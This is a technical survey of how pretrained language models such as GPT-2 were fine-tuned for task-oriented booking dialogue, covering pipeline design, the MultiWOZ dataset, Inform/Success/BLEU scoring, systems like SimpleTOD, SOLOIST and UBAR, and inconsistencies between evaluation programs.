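# Pretrained language models for task-oriented dialogue and their reliability in deployed conversation

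## Task-oriented dialogue and what pretrained language models changed

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that talks with a person, in speech or writing, to complete a specific task such as booking a table, changing a flight or setting an alarm. Unlike open-ended conversation with a chatbot, the exchange has a definite end point. Someone can check the outcome, for example whether the customer has a room in the right hotel for the right nights.

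The basic design dates from 1977, when Bobrow and colleagues built GUS, a travel-planning program. GUS relied on the frame, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe as a structure holding the details of the user's task. Each detail goes in a slot, so a flight frame has slots for origin, destination, date and time, and the program asks questions until it has filled them all. The design dominated industrial systems for over thirty years and reached phones around 2010 in assistants such as Apple's Siri.

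### One request through the pipeline

For most of that period, engineers built these systems as a pipeline of separate parts, each working on the output of the one before. For example, a visitor to Cambridge might type that they need a luxury hotel in the centre, a request similar to the example in *Hello, It's GPT-2* (Budzianowski and Vulić, 2019).

The first component, language understanding, identifies the sentence's domain (hotels rather than trains), the visitor's intent (to find a hotel rather than cancel one) and the words that fill slots. Typically, a neural network tags each word as the start of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither. The system then has to convert "luxury" to "expensive", because the database uses that label for prices.

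The state tracker then adds the result to the belief state, the system's record of everything the visitor has asked for. It now contains hotel, price expensive, area centre. If the visitor then mentions three nights from Monday, the tracker adds those values and keeps the old ones, so the visitor doesn't have to repeat the price. The tracker in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) stored a probability for every possible value of a slot instead of a single guess.

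The system then queries its database with the most probable value of each slot. If three hotels match, the part of Wen and colleagues' design that chooses the next move receives only the number of matches, on a scale from none to more than five, because it doesn't need the hotels' names at this point.

The dialogue policy chooses the system's next move. If three hotels match, the system might recommend one or ask about parking to shorten the list. If none match, it has to ask the visitor to relax a condition. The policy also decides when to check that the system has understood. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with four levels of confidence. When confidence is very low, the system rejects the utterance. When it is low, the system asks "Is that correct?" When it is fairly high, the system repeats the content inside its next question, and when it is very high, the system accepts the utterance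 without checking. Explicit checks make mistakes easy to correct, but they are slow and awkward.

Finally, the system writes the reply. Training dialogues can't include every hotel in every possible sentence, so designers use delexicalisation: they replace specific values with placeholders, and the model learns to write "[name] is in the [area] and has [stars] stars". The program then picks one of the three matching hotels and fills in its details. Because these details are copied from the database, the model cannot introduce errors into a phone number, but the reply can still describe the wrong hotel. Spoken systems add speech recognition before these steps and speech synthesis after them.

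### How errors pass from step to step

Each part uses the previous part's output without checking it. If the understanding step wrongly tags the area as "east", the tracker records "east", the database returns hotels in the east, and the visitor reads a fluent recommendation for the wrong side of town. Later parts are unlikely to catch the error because many systems pass on the belief state instead of the full conversation, as *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) points out.

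Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, measured how language-understanding errors affect task completion. They built a system for booking film tickets, wrote a program to play the customer, and corrupted the output of the understanding step. An agent that followed hand-written rules completed 41% of bookings with no corruption, 21% with errors in 10% of cases, and 12% with errors in 20%. An agent that had learned its policy by trial and error was less affected, completing 90%, 79% and 76% under the same conditions.

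Mistakes about the customer's intention did little harm in these runs. Mistakes about slots did more, and the most harmful was giving the right slot a wrong value. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agent has trouble noticing such a mistake and goes on to book the wrong ticket. Their main figures come from one domain and a simulated customer, though the learned agent also beat the rule-based agent in 110 sessions with eight real people. Even with perfect understanding, the rule-based agent succeeded only 41% of the time. In one failure, it booked three seats without answering the customer's questions about the cinema and the starting time.

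### Why labelled dialogues were scarce

Learned components did better than rules, but they needed examples labelled with the domain, intent and slot values of each turn, and often with the type of move the system made in reply. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) compares six earlier datasets, which held between 600 and 2,425 dialogues each.

Collecting dialogues was difficult for reasons besides money. Wen and colleagues gathered about 680 dialogues in roughly three days for about 400 US dollars, but these covered 99 restaurants in one city, with three slots to search by, and were of little use for anything else. They remark that technical support for Apple computers may have almost nothing in common with support for Windows, so a developer has to start collecting again for each new domain. Recording people as they use an existing system requires having a system already.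 Budzianowski and colleagues note that it also skews the data, because users simplify their language to suit a program that understands little.

### Retrieved replies and generated replies

Two other approaches avoided much of this labelling, and before 2019 each had a serious drawback.

A retrieval system picks the reply that best fits the conversation from a large stock of prepared ones. *Training Neural Response Selection for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Vulić and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which one neural network turns the conversation and each stored reply into vectors, then scores each reply by how closely its vector's direction matches the conversation's. The designer can read every reply the system could produce, delete the bad ones, and set a score below which the system stays silent. But Budzianowski and Vulić judged that the stock of replies is typically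 too small for the range of domains and tasks, and that the resulting behaviour is highly predictable.

A generative system composes its reply word by word, so in principle it can answer anything. The neural networks of the mid-2010s learned to do this from large collections of online conversation, without slot labels. They tended to give replies such as "I don't know" and "Thanks", which suit almost any message but are unhelpful. Wen and colleagues observe that these networks also could not query a database, so they could not look up a hotel for a user. For a booking service, retrieving a reply was safer than generating one.

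### Next-word prediction, fine-tuning and GPT-2

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Training adjusts the model so that the words people actually wrote become more probable. For a text of words w₁, w₂ and so on, it maximises the sum

L = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where w₀ marks the beginning. After "the hotel is in the city", the model gains by giving "centre" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label anything, and the supply of training material is as large as the supply of writing.

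Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training, for a much shorter time, on a small set of examples from the target task. Henderson and colleagues had already shown with a retrieval model how little time this can take. They pretrained the model once on 727 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies, which took 18 hours, and then adapted it to each new domain in minutes. The largest labelled collection of task dialogues at the time had 115,424 turns, about one for every 6,300 Reddit pairs.

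In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists "more capable dialogue agents" among the likely uses. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because of the risk of misuse, then a medium-sized one in May. Researchers could fine-tune both versions.

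Budzianowski and Vulić complained that earlier task-oriented dialogue models had to learn grammar, reasoning, decision making and language generation together from "absurdly small amounts" of data. GPT-2 had already learned grammar and much of the general knowledge in pretraining, so a few thousand dialogues might be enough to teach it the rest. Using it also removed some of the engineering. Budzianowski and Vulić wrote the belief state as ordinary text (roughly "hotel price expensive area centre"), did the same with the number of database matches, added both to the conversation, and had the model continue the text. Their fine-tuned models came close to the performance of a purpose-built system but did not clearly exceed it.

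When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI reported that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics, and that a good one usually took a few tries. Its faults included writing about fires burning under water. This unreliability matters in deployment because customers get the first response, with no researcher to discard the bad ones.

### MultiWOZ

Most of the GPT-2 work on task-oriented dialogue used a single dataset, MultiWOZ (Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz), for training and testing. The name comes from a research method in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. To build the dataset, Budzianowski and colleagues recruited 1,249 online crowd workers and gave them two roles. The "user" received a task in instalments, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, booking it for three people and five nights from Monday, getting the reference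 number, and then looking for a restaurant in the same area. The "wizard" played a clerk at a tourist information centre and had access to the database.

The wizard, the worker playing the clerk, entered the user's wishes into a web form to search the database, and the form kept them from turn to turn. This recorded the belief state during the conversation, so nobody had to add it afterwards. Some tasks began with conditions that no database entry could meet, so the user had to change their mind halfway, as real customers do. Different workers could contribute to the same conversation as long as they first read the earlier turns.

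The result was 10,438 dialogues in seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police. Of these, 7,032 span more than one domain and average about 15 turns. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (Nekvinda and Dušek, 2021) reprints a typical short dialogue. A visitor wants a train that reaches Birmingham New Street by 16:15. The clerk asks which day, learns that the visitor is leaving from Cambridge on Friday, and offers a train that leaves at 13:01, arrives at 15:44 and costs 75.10 pounds. The visitor books for three, receives a total of 225.30 pounds and a reference number, and then asks about Queens' College. The clerk gives its address, postcode, phone number and entrance fee.

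The labels were less reliable than the conversations. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) changed the belief state in over 40% of turns, and *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021) then found errors in more than 41% of the turns in that corrected version. Systems that used these datasets were therefore trained or tested partly on incorrect labels.

### Inform, Success, BLEU and the combined score

The usual MultiWOZ test uses recorded dialogues instead of live conversation. For each turn, the system receives the dialogue up to that point and supplies the next reply. A program then scores the replies in four ways.

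Inform rate is the share of dialogues in which, for every domain the visitor's task covers, the last entity the system offered meets all the visitor's conditions. Success rate is the share in which the system did this and also gave every detail the task told the visitor to ask for, such as a phone number, so it can never exceed Inform rate.

BLEU, which researchers borrowed from machine translation, measures how far the system's wording overlaps with the human clerk's. It takes the share of the system's single words that also occur in the clerk's reply, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares into a geometric mean. If the system's text is shorter than the clerk's, it multiplies the result by a penalty, exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the clerk's text and c the length of the system's. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues give the usual formula for adding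 everything up, with each measure on a scale of 100:

Combined score = BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success)

DAMD, a strong rival system that did not use GPT-2, had reported scores of 76.3 for Inform, 60.4 for Success and 16.6 for BLEU, giving a combined score of 85 out of a possible 200.

The hotel request can serve as a test set of one dialogue. The visitor's task is to find an expensive hotel in the centre and get its phone number and postcode. The system first replies "[name] is in the [area] and has [stars] stars". Because the reply has a placeholder instead of a name, the scoring program identifies the hotels on offer by running the system's belief state against the database. In Nekvinda and Dušek's version, the dialogue passes Inform if every hotel the search returns meets the visitor's conditions. Here all three do, so Inform is 100. If the tracker had missed the word "luxury", the search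 would also have returned cheap hotels, and the dialogue would have failed both Inform and Success, whatever the system wrote afterwards.

The visitor now asks for the phone number and postcode, and the system answers "the phone number is [phone]". Success is 0 because the answer leaves out the postcode.

For BLEU, suppose the clerk's first reply was the same nine words as the system's, and the second was the ten-word "the phone number is [phone] and the postcode is [postcode]". Everything the system wrote also occurs in the clerk's text, so all four shares are 1. The system used 14 words against the clerk's 19, so the penalty is exp(1 − 19/14), or about 0.70, and BLEU is 70. The combined score is 70 + 0.5 × (100 + 0) = 120. The reply "you can ring [phone] and find it at [postcode]" answers both questions, but taken alone it gets a BLEU of zero because it shares no run of three words with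 the clerk's.

### Average success and dependability

All four numbers are averages over a test set, so they do not show how reliable a system is for an individual customer. If a system books the right room in 80 of 100 test dialogues, it might always handle 80 kinds of request and always fail on the other 20, or it might handle every request correctly four times in five. In the second case, a customer who makes three separate bookings has only about an even chance of getting all of them right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). A single pass through recorded dialogues gives the same 80% in both cases. It also gives equal weight to every failure, so a system that reports it cannot find a room loses as much as one that confirms a booking in the wrong hotel.

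Inform and Success were designed to measure how often a system succeeds. Judging whether a particular customer can depend on the system also requires knowing how it behaves when the same request is repeated and how bad its failures are.

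## Experiments that fine-tuned GPT-2 on recorded dialogues

In the first of these experiments, Budzianowski and Vulić (2019) used GPT-2 only for the last two steps of the pipeline, choosing the next move and writing the reply. They gave the model the correct belief state at every turn of the test, so it did not have to work out what the visitor wanted. Within a year, other researchers had fine-tuned a single GPT-2 to do everything from reading the visitor's sentence to writing the reply, except the database search.

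### A chatbot's training method applied to booking

Budzianowski and Vulić adopted the training method of *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019), a chatbot built on GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. OpenAI had pretrained GPT on about 7,000 unpublished books. Wolf, Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned it on small talk between crowd workers, each of whom played a character with a short profile ("I like to ski"). The chatbot picked the real next line out of 20 candidates 80.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the strongest baseline.

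A language model reads its input as one run of text, with nothing to mark who is speaking. GPT represents each word by adding two lists of numbers, called embeddings, one for the word and one for its position. Wolf and colleagues added a third embedding for the speaker, and the model learned its values during fine-tuning. Budzianowski and Vulić did the same, with one embedding for the user and one for the system.

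Fine-tuning had two objectives. One was next-word prediction, as in pretraining. For the other, the model read the conversation followed by a candidate reply, and a small extra layer turned its final internal state into a score. A function called softmax converted the candidates' scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and training raised the probability of the real reply. Budzianowski and Vulić used two candidates per conversation and, following the chatbot, gave next-word prediction twice the weight:

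Loss = 2 × (next-word loss) + (reply-choice loss)

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. If the model gives the clerk's real reply a probability of 0.8, the reply-choice loss is 0.22. If the next-word loss averages 1.5, the total is 2 × 1.5 + 0.22 = 3.22. The reply-choice loss trains the model to score how well a whole reply fits the conversation, which next-word prediction does only indirectly. Neither paper measured how much it helped, and a later system did better without it.

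Earlier systems had passed the belief state and the database result to the network as numbers, for example a row of on/off values for "no matches", "one match" and so on. Because Budzianowski and Vulić wrote both as words, a developer could add a new source of information by adding text to the input, without redesigning the network.

### Greedy and nucleus sampling

A separate rule chooses each word from a language model's probabilities. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable next word. Nucleus sampling keeps just enough of the most probable words to reach a set total probability, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one word at random using those probabilities.

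Suppose a reply about a hotel so far reads "[name] is in the", and the model gives the placeholder "[area]" a probability of 0.6, "centre" 0.2 and "north" 0.1. Greedy sampling always chooses "[area]", which the program then replaces with the correct area from the database. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 keeps both "[area]" and "centre", and chooses "[area]" 75% of the time. The other 25% of replies would say the hotel is in the centre, regardless of its actual location.

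Researchers had turned to nucleus sampling because greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive replies in open conversation. Budzianowski and Vulić tried both methods on MultiWOZ with the original GPT and the small and medium versions of GPT-2. Their baseline was a purpose-built neural network that also received the correct belief state. The combined scores below are calculated with the usual formula.

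| Sampling | Measure | Baseline | GPT | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Inform | 76.7 | 71.5 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Greedy | Success | 64.6 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 61.4 |
| Greedy | BLEU | 18.1 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Greedy | Combined | 88.7 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Nucleus | Inform | 72.6 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 |
| Nucleus | Success | 57.6 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 61.2 |
| Nucleus | BLEU | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
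| Nucleus | Combined | 80.9 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 84.1 |

The baseline scored higher than GPT-2 medium on Inform and Success with greedy sampling, but lower with nucleus sampling. Budzianowski and Vulić write that nucleus sampling improved the GPT-2 models on both measures, but their figures show a gain of about three points on Inform and no change in Success. GPT-2 medium took the lead mostly because the baseline lost seven points of Success. Comparing each model's better result is fairer, since nobody would deploy the baseline with a setting that harms it, and there the baseline stays ahead, 88.7 to 85.2.

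BLEU fell for every model under nucleus sampling. Budzianowski and Vulić suggest that more varied wording makes the model less likely to produce the special vocabulary of the task, such as placeholders. A year later, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also found that nucleus sampling lowered their scores, so they kept greedy sampling. They argue that random sampling is less reliable when a task needs precision. Greedy sampling should also always produce the same reply to the same conversation, so a developer can check the reply in advance.

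### Which replies people preferred

Budzianowski and Vulić then showed pairs of replies to native English-speaking crowd workers and asked which they preferred. They collected more than 300 judgements for each pair of models. GPT beat the baseline 59% to 41%, but GPT-2 medium lost to it 45% to 55%. GPT-2 and GPT were almost level, at 51% to 49%. The human clerk's original reply won every comparison, though narrowly, by 54% to 46% against either pretrained model and 57% to 43% against the baseline.

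If raters had no preference, chance would move the split among 300 judgements more than six points from even only about one time in twenty. GPT's win is therefore probably real, but GPT-2's loss could be due to chance. Budzianowski and Vulić call the results inconclusive. The clerk's narrow wins suggest that judging single replies isn't a very sensitive test, since people often can't tell from one reply whether the conversation is going well.

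One of their sample dialogues illustrates this. A visitor asks for a taxi to arrive by a certain time. The baseline asks where the visitor is leaving from. The GPT-2 reply offers to help, then asks where the visitor is going and "what time you want to leave or arrive by", although the visitor has just given the arrival time. The GPT-2 reply is friendlier but less competent. When the visitor names the two places, both systems reply that the taxi is booked. No booking takes place in a test on recorded dialogues, so nothing checks this claim.

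In another sample, GPT-2 does better. The visitor wants a restaurant serving unusual food in a particular part of town, and the search finds none. The baseline replies that there are no restaurants in that part of town, a much broader claim than the search supports. GPT-2 replies that no restaurants match the description.

### Was GPT-2 "on par"?

Budzianowski and Vulić describe their model in the abstract as "on par with a strong task-specific neural baseline", but in the introduction they write that it still falls "slightly short" by automatic measures.

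Whether it is fair to call GPT-2 "on par" with the baseline depends on which baseline result is used. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SOLOIST*, list the baseline published with MultiWOZ in 2018 at a combined score of 84.9, almost the same as GPT-2 medium's 85.2, but the baseline in the 2019 experiment reached 88.7. The MultiWOZ test set has 1,000 dialogues, so two equally good systems can easily differ by up to about four points on Inform or Success. GPT-2's three-point deficit on Success could therefore be chance, but its deficit of nearly six points on Inform probably isn't.

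The baseline was also weaker than two systems from 2019, LaRL and HDSA, which had combined scores of 93.8 and 99.5 in the same setting. Budzianowski and Vulić cite both papers. Their experiment supports the conclusion that GPT-2 came close to an ordinary system with far less specialised engineering, but was well behind the best.

They also looked at a sample of dialogues and report that "only around 50%" were successful "both with the baseline and with the GPT-based models". This could mean that each system succeeded about half the time, or that about half the dialogues succeeded with both. The second reading fits better with Success rates above 60% and with their suggestion that combining the two systems might work well. On that reading, roughly 11% of the dialogues succeeded only with GPT-2 medium (greedy sampling), 15% succeeded only with the baseline, and about a quarter failed with both.

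### What the oracle belief state hid

An oracle is correct information that a test supplies but a live system would have to work out. In the 2019 experiment, the belief state and the number of matching hotels came from the dataset's labels, regardless of how the visitor phrased the request. The test therefore could not reveal mistakes in understanding the visitor, a limitation Budzianowski and Vulić acknowledge.

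Results for DAMD, the rival system that did not use GPT-2, suggest how much the oracle belief state helps. With it, DAMD scored 89.2 on Inform and 77.9 on Success. When DAMD had to produce its own belief state, the scores fell to 76.3 and 60.4, so about one dialogue in six succeeded only because the test supplied the belief state. The 2019 GPT-2 model could not be tested without the oracle because it could not produce a belief state. To serve a real visitor, it would have needed a separate tracker, whose errors would have added to its own.

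### SimpleTOD and the single sequence

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues dropped the separate tracker. In their system, SimpleTOD, GPT-2 writes the belief state, the system's next action and the reply, in that order, as one continuous text. Yang, Li and Quan (2020), in *UBAR*, credit Ham and colleagues with first putting these steps in one sequence. Ham and colleagues' GPT-2 system relied on hand-written rules to handle different database results, which SimpleTOD replaced with additional text.

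Each training example covers one turn of a dialogue. For the hotel request, it would look roughly like this:

| Segment | Text in the training example | Source when the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Context | i need a luxury hotel in the centre please | The visitor |
| Belief state | hotel pricerange expensive, hotel area centre | The model |
| Database result | 3 matches | The database |
| Actions | hotel inform name, hotel inform area, hotel inform stars | The model |
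| Reply | [name] is in the [area] and has [stars] stars | The model |

Special markers open and close each segment, and others show whether the user or the system is speaking. In a later turn, the context would also contain all earlier user and system lines.

If C, B, D, A and S stand for the five segments in order, the rules of probability allow the probability of the whole text to be split up:

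p(C, B, D, A, S) = p(C) × p(B | C) × p(D | C, B) × p(A | C, B, D) × p(S | C, B, D, A)

The last four factors correspond to the old pipeline: tracking what the visitor wants, searching, choosing a move and writing the reply. Each factor splits further into one probability per word, given all the words before it. Training then minimises a single sum:

L = − Σₜ Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here t indexes the training examples and i indexes the words in each. This is the next-word objective from GPT-2's pretraining, applied to text with a particular layout.

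If the model gives "expensive" a probability of 0.9 after "hotel pricerange", the word adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Words in the reply count the same way, so the loss gives a wrong price range no more weight than a wrong adjective, even though the wrong price range may send the visitor to the wrong hotel.

When a visitor writes, the model first generates the belief state and stops at the marker that closes it. An ordinary program searches the database and appends the number of matches. The model then generates the actions and the reply, and the program fills in the placeholders. Unlike many pipelines, the model uses the full conversation as input when it writes the reply, and it generates a new belief state at every turn. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found cases where the model corrected an earlier mistake in the belief state at a later turn.

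### How well SimpleTOD tracked the visitor's request

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues scored the belief states by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns in which every slot and value exactly matches the label. SimpleTOD scored 55.76% on MultiWOZ 2.1, above the previous best of 55.3% from a system called TripPy. In about 44% of turns, its belief state differed from the label in at least one slot or value.

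Some of these differences came from faulty labels. In one dialogue, the visitor asks for a table at 11:15, or at 10:15 if that isn't available. The conversation so far doesn't show which time is free, but the label is 10:15, so a system that records 11:15 is marked wrong on that turn. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues corrected some of the faulty labels in the test set, the score rose to 57.47%. Faulty labels accounted for only part of the problem, at least by their corrections.

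The task can be hard even with perfect labels. In another dialogue, the visitor asks about a theatre, then a guesthouse, and finally wants a taxi from "the theatre" to "the guesthouse" at 14:45. The tracker has to output the names of both, which appeared several turns earlier. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues give this as an example of their model handling a long conversation about several topics.

### Where SimpleTOD's gains came from

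The headline result is that SimpleTOD beat DAMD, the earlier best system, by 8.1 points on Inform, 9.7 on Success and about 7 on the combined score. Both systems produced their own belief states. The comparison becomes less clear when the different versions of SimpleTOD are side by side:

| System | Database result it received | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | Oracle | 76.3 | 60.4 | 16.6 | 85.0 |
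| SimpleTOD | Oracle | 78.1 | 63.4 | 16.9 | 87.7 |
| SimpleTOD | Search with its own belief state | 81.4 | 69.7 | 16.1 | 91.7 |
| SimpleTOD | None | 84.4 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 92.3 |

The large gains come from the last version of SimpleTOD, which received no information about the search results when it chose its action and wrote its reply. When SimpleTOD had the same oracle information as DAMD, it led DAMD by only 1.8 points on Inform and 3.0 on Success.

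The version that isn't given a count of database matches scores highest, which Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute partly to mismatches between the belief states and the database, for example in the spelling of a restaurant's name. A correct request can then appear to have no matches, and the misleading count does more harm than having no count. Leaving out the count is harmless in the test, but operators should be most reluctant to use this version in a real service, because it can't tell a visitor that no hotel matches and may offer a room where there isn't one.

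To measure the effect of pretraining, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained the same six-layer network on MultiWOZ from random starting values. It reached a joint goal accuracy of 16% and a combined score of 62.9, compared with 55% and 93.0 for the pretrained version. A twelve-layer network showed a similar gap. Among these experiments, this comparison gives the most direct support for the idea that pretraining on general text can make up for a shortage of labelled dialogues.

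The markers for speakers and for the ends of segments mattered about as much. Removing both kinds lowered the combined score from 93.0 to 26.7. Without the end markers, the model produced belief states and replies that were much too long.

A larger model didn't help consistently. The twelve-layer GPT-2 tracked the visitor's request slightly better than the six-layer one and had a higher Inform rate, 88.0 against 85.0, but a lower Success rate, 61.7 against 70.5. The headline 55.76% for tracking comes from the larger model, while the best combined score comes from the smaller one.

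### Learning a new task from a few dialogues

The main promise of pretraining was that developers would need fewer labelled dialogues. Peng and colleagues tested this with SOLOIST, a similar single-sequence system that leaves out the actions and so needs no labels for them. They trained GPT-2 on about 36,000 labelled dialogues from two other collections before fine-tuning it on the target task. They also trained the model to tell whether the parts of a sequence belonged together, and in half of the cases they swapped the belief state, the reply or both for random ones from elsewhere in the data.

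On the full MultiWOZ data, SOLOIST scored 85.5 on Inform and 72.9 on Success using its own predicted belief states. Peng and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a probability threshold of 0.2 to 0.5, which stays close to greedy decoding because the most likely word's probability alone often exceeds that threshold.

The differences were larger with little data. With only 80 dialogues from MultiWOZ, DAMD had a Success rate of 9.1, the GPT-2 model without the extra dialogue training 24.4, and SOLOIST 35.3. With 1,600 dialogues, the rates were 44.1, 52.2 and 60.1. Pretraining on general text helped, and pretraining on other task dialogues helped further. Even so, SOLOIST fine-tuned on 80 dialogues failed in about two dialogues out of three, which isn't usable, and it needed many more examples to reach 60%. Its extra pretraining also relied on the labelling already done for those 36,000 dialogues.

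Peng and colleagues then had people converse with a model fine-tuned on ten dialogues per domain, and a human teacher corrected the system's mistakes in five of the resulting dialogues. Success rose from 10% to 32% for restaurants but stayed at 22.5% for hotels. They estimate that the restaurant corrections took 61 edits, compared with 396 for labelling five new dialogues from scratch.

Live trial results varied widely depending on who ran the trial. SOLOIST completed 91.67% of tasks in its developers' trial with crowd workers, while a variant of it completed 77% in *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (2021).

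### UBAR and the whole conversation

SimpleTOD and SOLOIST had to write each reply themselves, but Yang and colleagues noticed that the test took the preceding conversation from the recorded dialogue. At the fourth turn, the history contained the human clerk's first three replies, so if the system had offered the wrong hotel at turn two, that mistake was no longer in the history at turn three. A live system has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes.

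UBAR treats the whole conversation as one sequence. The sequence starts with the visitor's first line, followed by the belief state, database result, actions and reply, then the visitor's second line, and so on to the end. The model is a reduced version of GPT-2, fine-tuned with next-word loss as the only objective. In the test, it reads the visitor's recorded lines together with everything it has produced itself. This is closer to real use, because an early mistake stays in the history and can affect later turns.

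UBAR scored 95.4 on Inform, 80.7 on Success and 105.1 combined, about ten points above SOLOIST. To find out where the improvement came from, Yang and colleagues built a comparison system that they trained one turn at a time, like SimpleTOD, and varied the history that each system read:

| System | History it read during the test | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by turn | The clerk's replies | 94.8 |
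| Trained by turn | Its own replies | 101.8 |
| UBAR | The clerk's replies, with correct belief states and actions | 100.1 |
| UBAR | Everything it had produced itself | 105.1 |

The turn-level system scored seven points higher when only the clerk's replies were replaced with its own. So roughly two thirds of UBAR's lead over it came from changing the test, and about a third from training on whole conversations. Surprisingly, the system did worse with correct information than with its own output.

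An example from Yang and colleagues shows why. A visitor wants a four-star hotel with free parking, and UBAR asks about price range or area instead of naming a hotel. The clerk in the original conversation had named one, so the visitor's next recorded line is a request to book it. If UBAR's context contains its own earlier replies, no hotel has been named, so it names one now. If the context contains the clerk's replies instead, a hotel has already been named, so UBAR continues without naming one and the dialogue fails.

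Reading its own output thus lets the system make up for an omission. But the example also shows a limit of the test. A real visitor who had been asked about price would have answered, and wouldn't have tried to book a hotel that nobody had mentioned. UBAR removed the clerk's turns from the history, but the visitor's turns were still written years earlier in response to the clerk, so the visitor can't react to the system in any test on recorded dialogues.

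Yang and colleagues also trained UBAR on four domains and tested it on the fifth. Combined scores ranged from 40.6 for restaurants, which have a slot for type of food that no other domain shares, to 64.2 for trains. Fine-tuning on 100 dialogues from the new domain raised the scores to between 70 and 80, still below the 102 to 106 that UBAR reached when it trained on all five domains.

That extra training also made the model worse at domains it had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After it learned about hotels from 100 dialogues, its average on the other four domains fell from 99.0 to 84.9. When the new domain was restaurants, the average fell by only about one point. An operator who adds a service to such a system would have to retest all the old ones, whereas a pipeline's separate parts are easier to change one at a time.

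### Errors during use and the repairs around the model

UBAR trains on the clerk's recorded turns, but in the test it reads its own earlier output. Prajapat and Toshniwal (2024), in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this exposure bias. The words before each prediction are always correct in training, but in use they may include the model's own mistakes, which it has never learned to continue from.

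One experiment added a reward for completing the visitor's task to a model like UBAR, so that training no longer depended only on predicting each next word correctly. Success rose from 82.0 to 84.6 and Inform from 93.7 to 95.2, but on 1,000 dialogues differences this small could be due to chance. Oddly, the weight chosen for combining Success and BLEU in the reward makes BLEU count negatively, and BLEU did fall slightly.

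The clearest account of what a single model still needed around it comes from a competition. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining*, entered a GPT-2 system, trained much like SOLOIST, in the Ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge. Its organisers ranked entries by conversations with people, and the system tied for first place. (At the previous challenge, according to Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge*, a GPT-2 system had come first with people, and a system of separate components with hand-written rules had come first with a simulated user.)

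The system needed a good deal of hand-written code to detect failures in the model's output and have the model generate alternatives until one passed. In one case the model wrote the name of a swimming pool with a comma in it, which broke the format of the belief state and caused a program error. In another, the reply contained a placeholder for the day of a booking when the visitor hadn't given a day. Sometimes the model asked the same question twice.

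Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules to change the replies before the visitor saw them. When the model booked a train and gave only the train number, the total price and a reference, people often asked questions to check that it was the right train, which could disrupt the dialogue. The rules added the departure time, the stations and the number of passengers. The history given to the model still contained its original reply, to keep the input similar to its training data.

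A single fine-tuned GPT-2 could track the user's request, choose an action and write the reply, and it scored better on the usual metrics than the separate components of the time. It still needed checks between those steps, though. Engineers can read the belief state and the actions because the model writes them out, much as they could inspect what one part of a pipeline passed to the next, but nothing ensures that the reply agrees with either.

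These scores are now out of date. Researchers first applied the same design to T5, another pretrained model, and one T5 system, MTTOD, reached a combined score of 107.5 on MultiWOZ 2.1. Developers of current service agents generally use far larger general-purpose models, which they direct with written instructions and connect to tools, instead of fine-tuning a small model on labelled dialogues.

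## Whether scores on recorded dialogues predict success in conversation

Researchers compared the GPT-2 systems of 2019 and 2020 mainly by their Inform, Success and BLEU scores on MultiWOZ. Such a comparison is useful only if every research group scores the same replies in the same way and a system with a higher score does better when somebody talks to it, but neither turned out to be a safe assumption.

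### The same replies under different scoring programs

MultiWOZ came with a scoring program, but many groups changed it or wrote their own. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reran older systems for *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, their results didn't match the published ones. They traced the mismatch to a few lines of code that treat train journeys differently in the original program and in the one used by the developers of LaRL, a rival system. The human clerks' replies have an Inform rate of 75.7 under the original program and 90.0 under LaRL's.

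Using different scoring programs distorted at least one published comparison. The LaRL paper compared its model's Inform rate of 82.8 with the MultiWOZ baseline's 71.3, which came from the original program. When Wu and colleagues scored the baseline with LaRL's program, its Inform rate was 82.5, which cut LaRL's lead from 11.5 points to 0.3. LaRL's lead on Success shrank from 18 points to 6.

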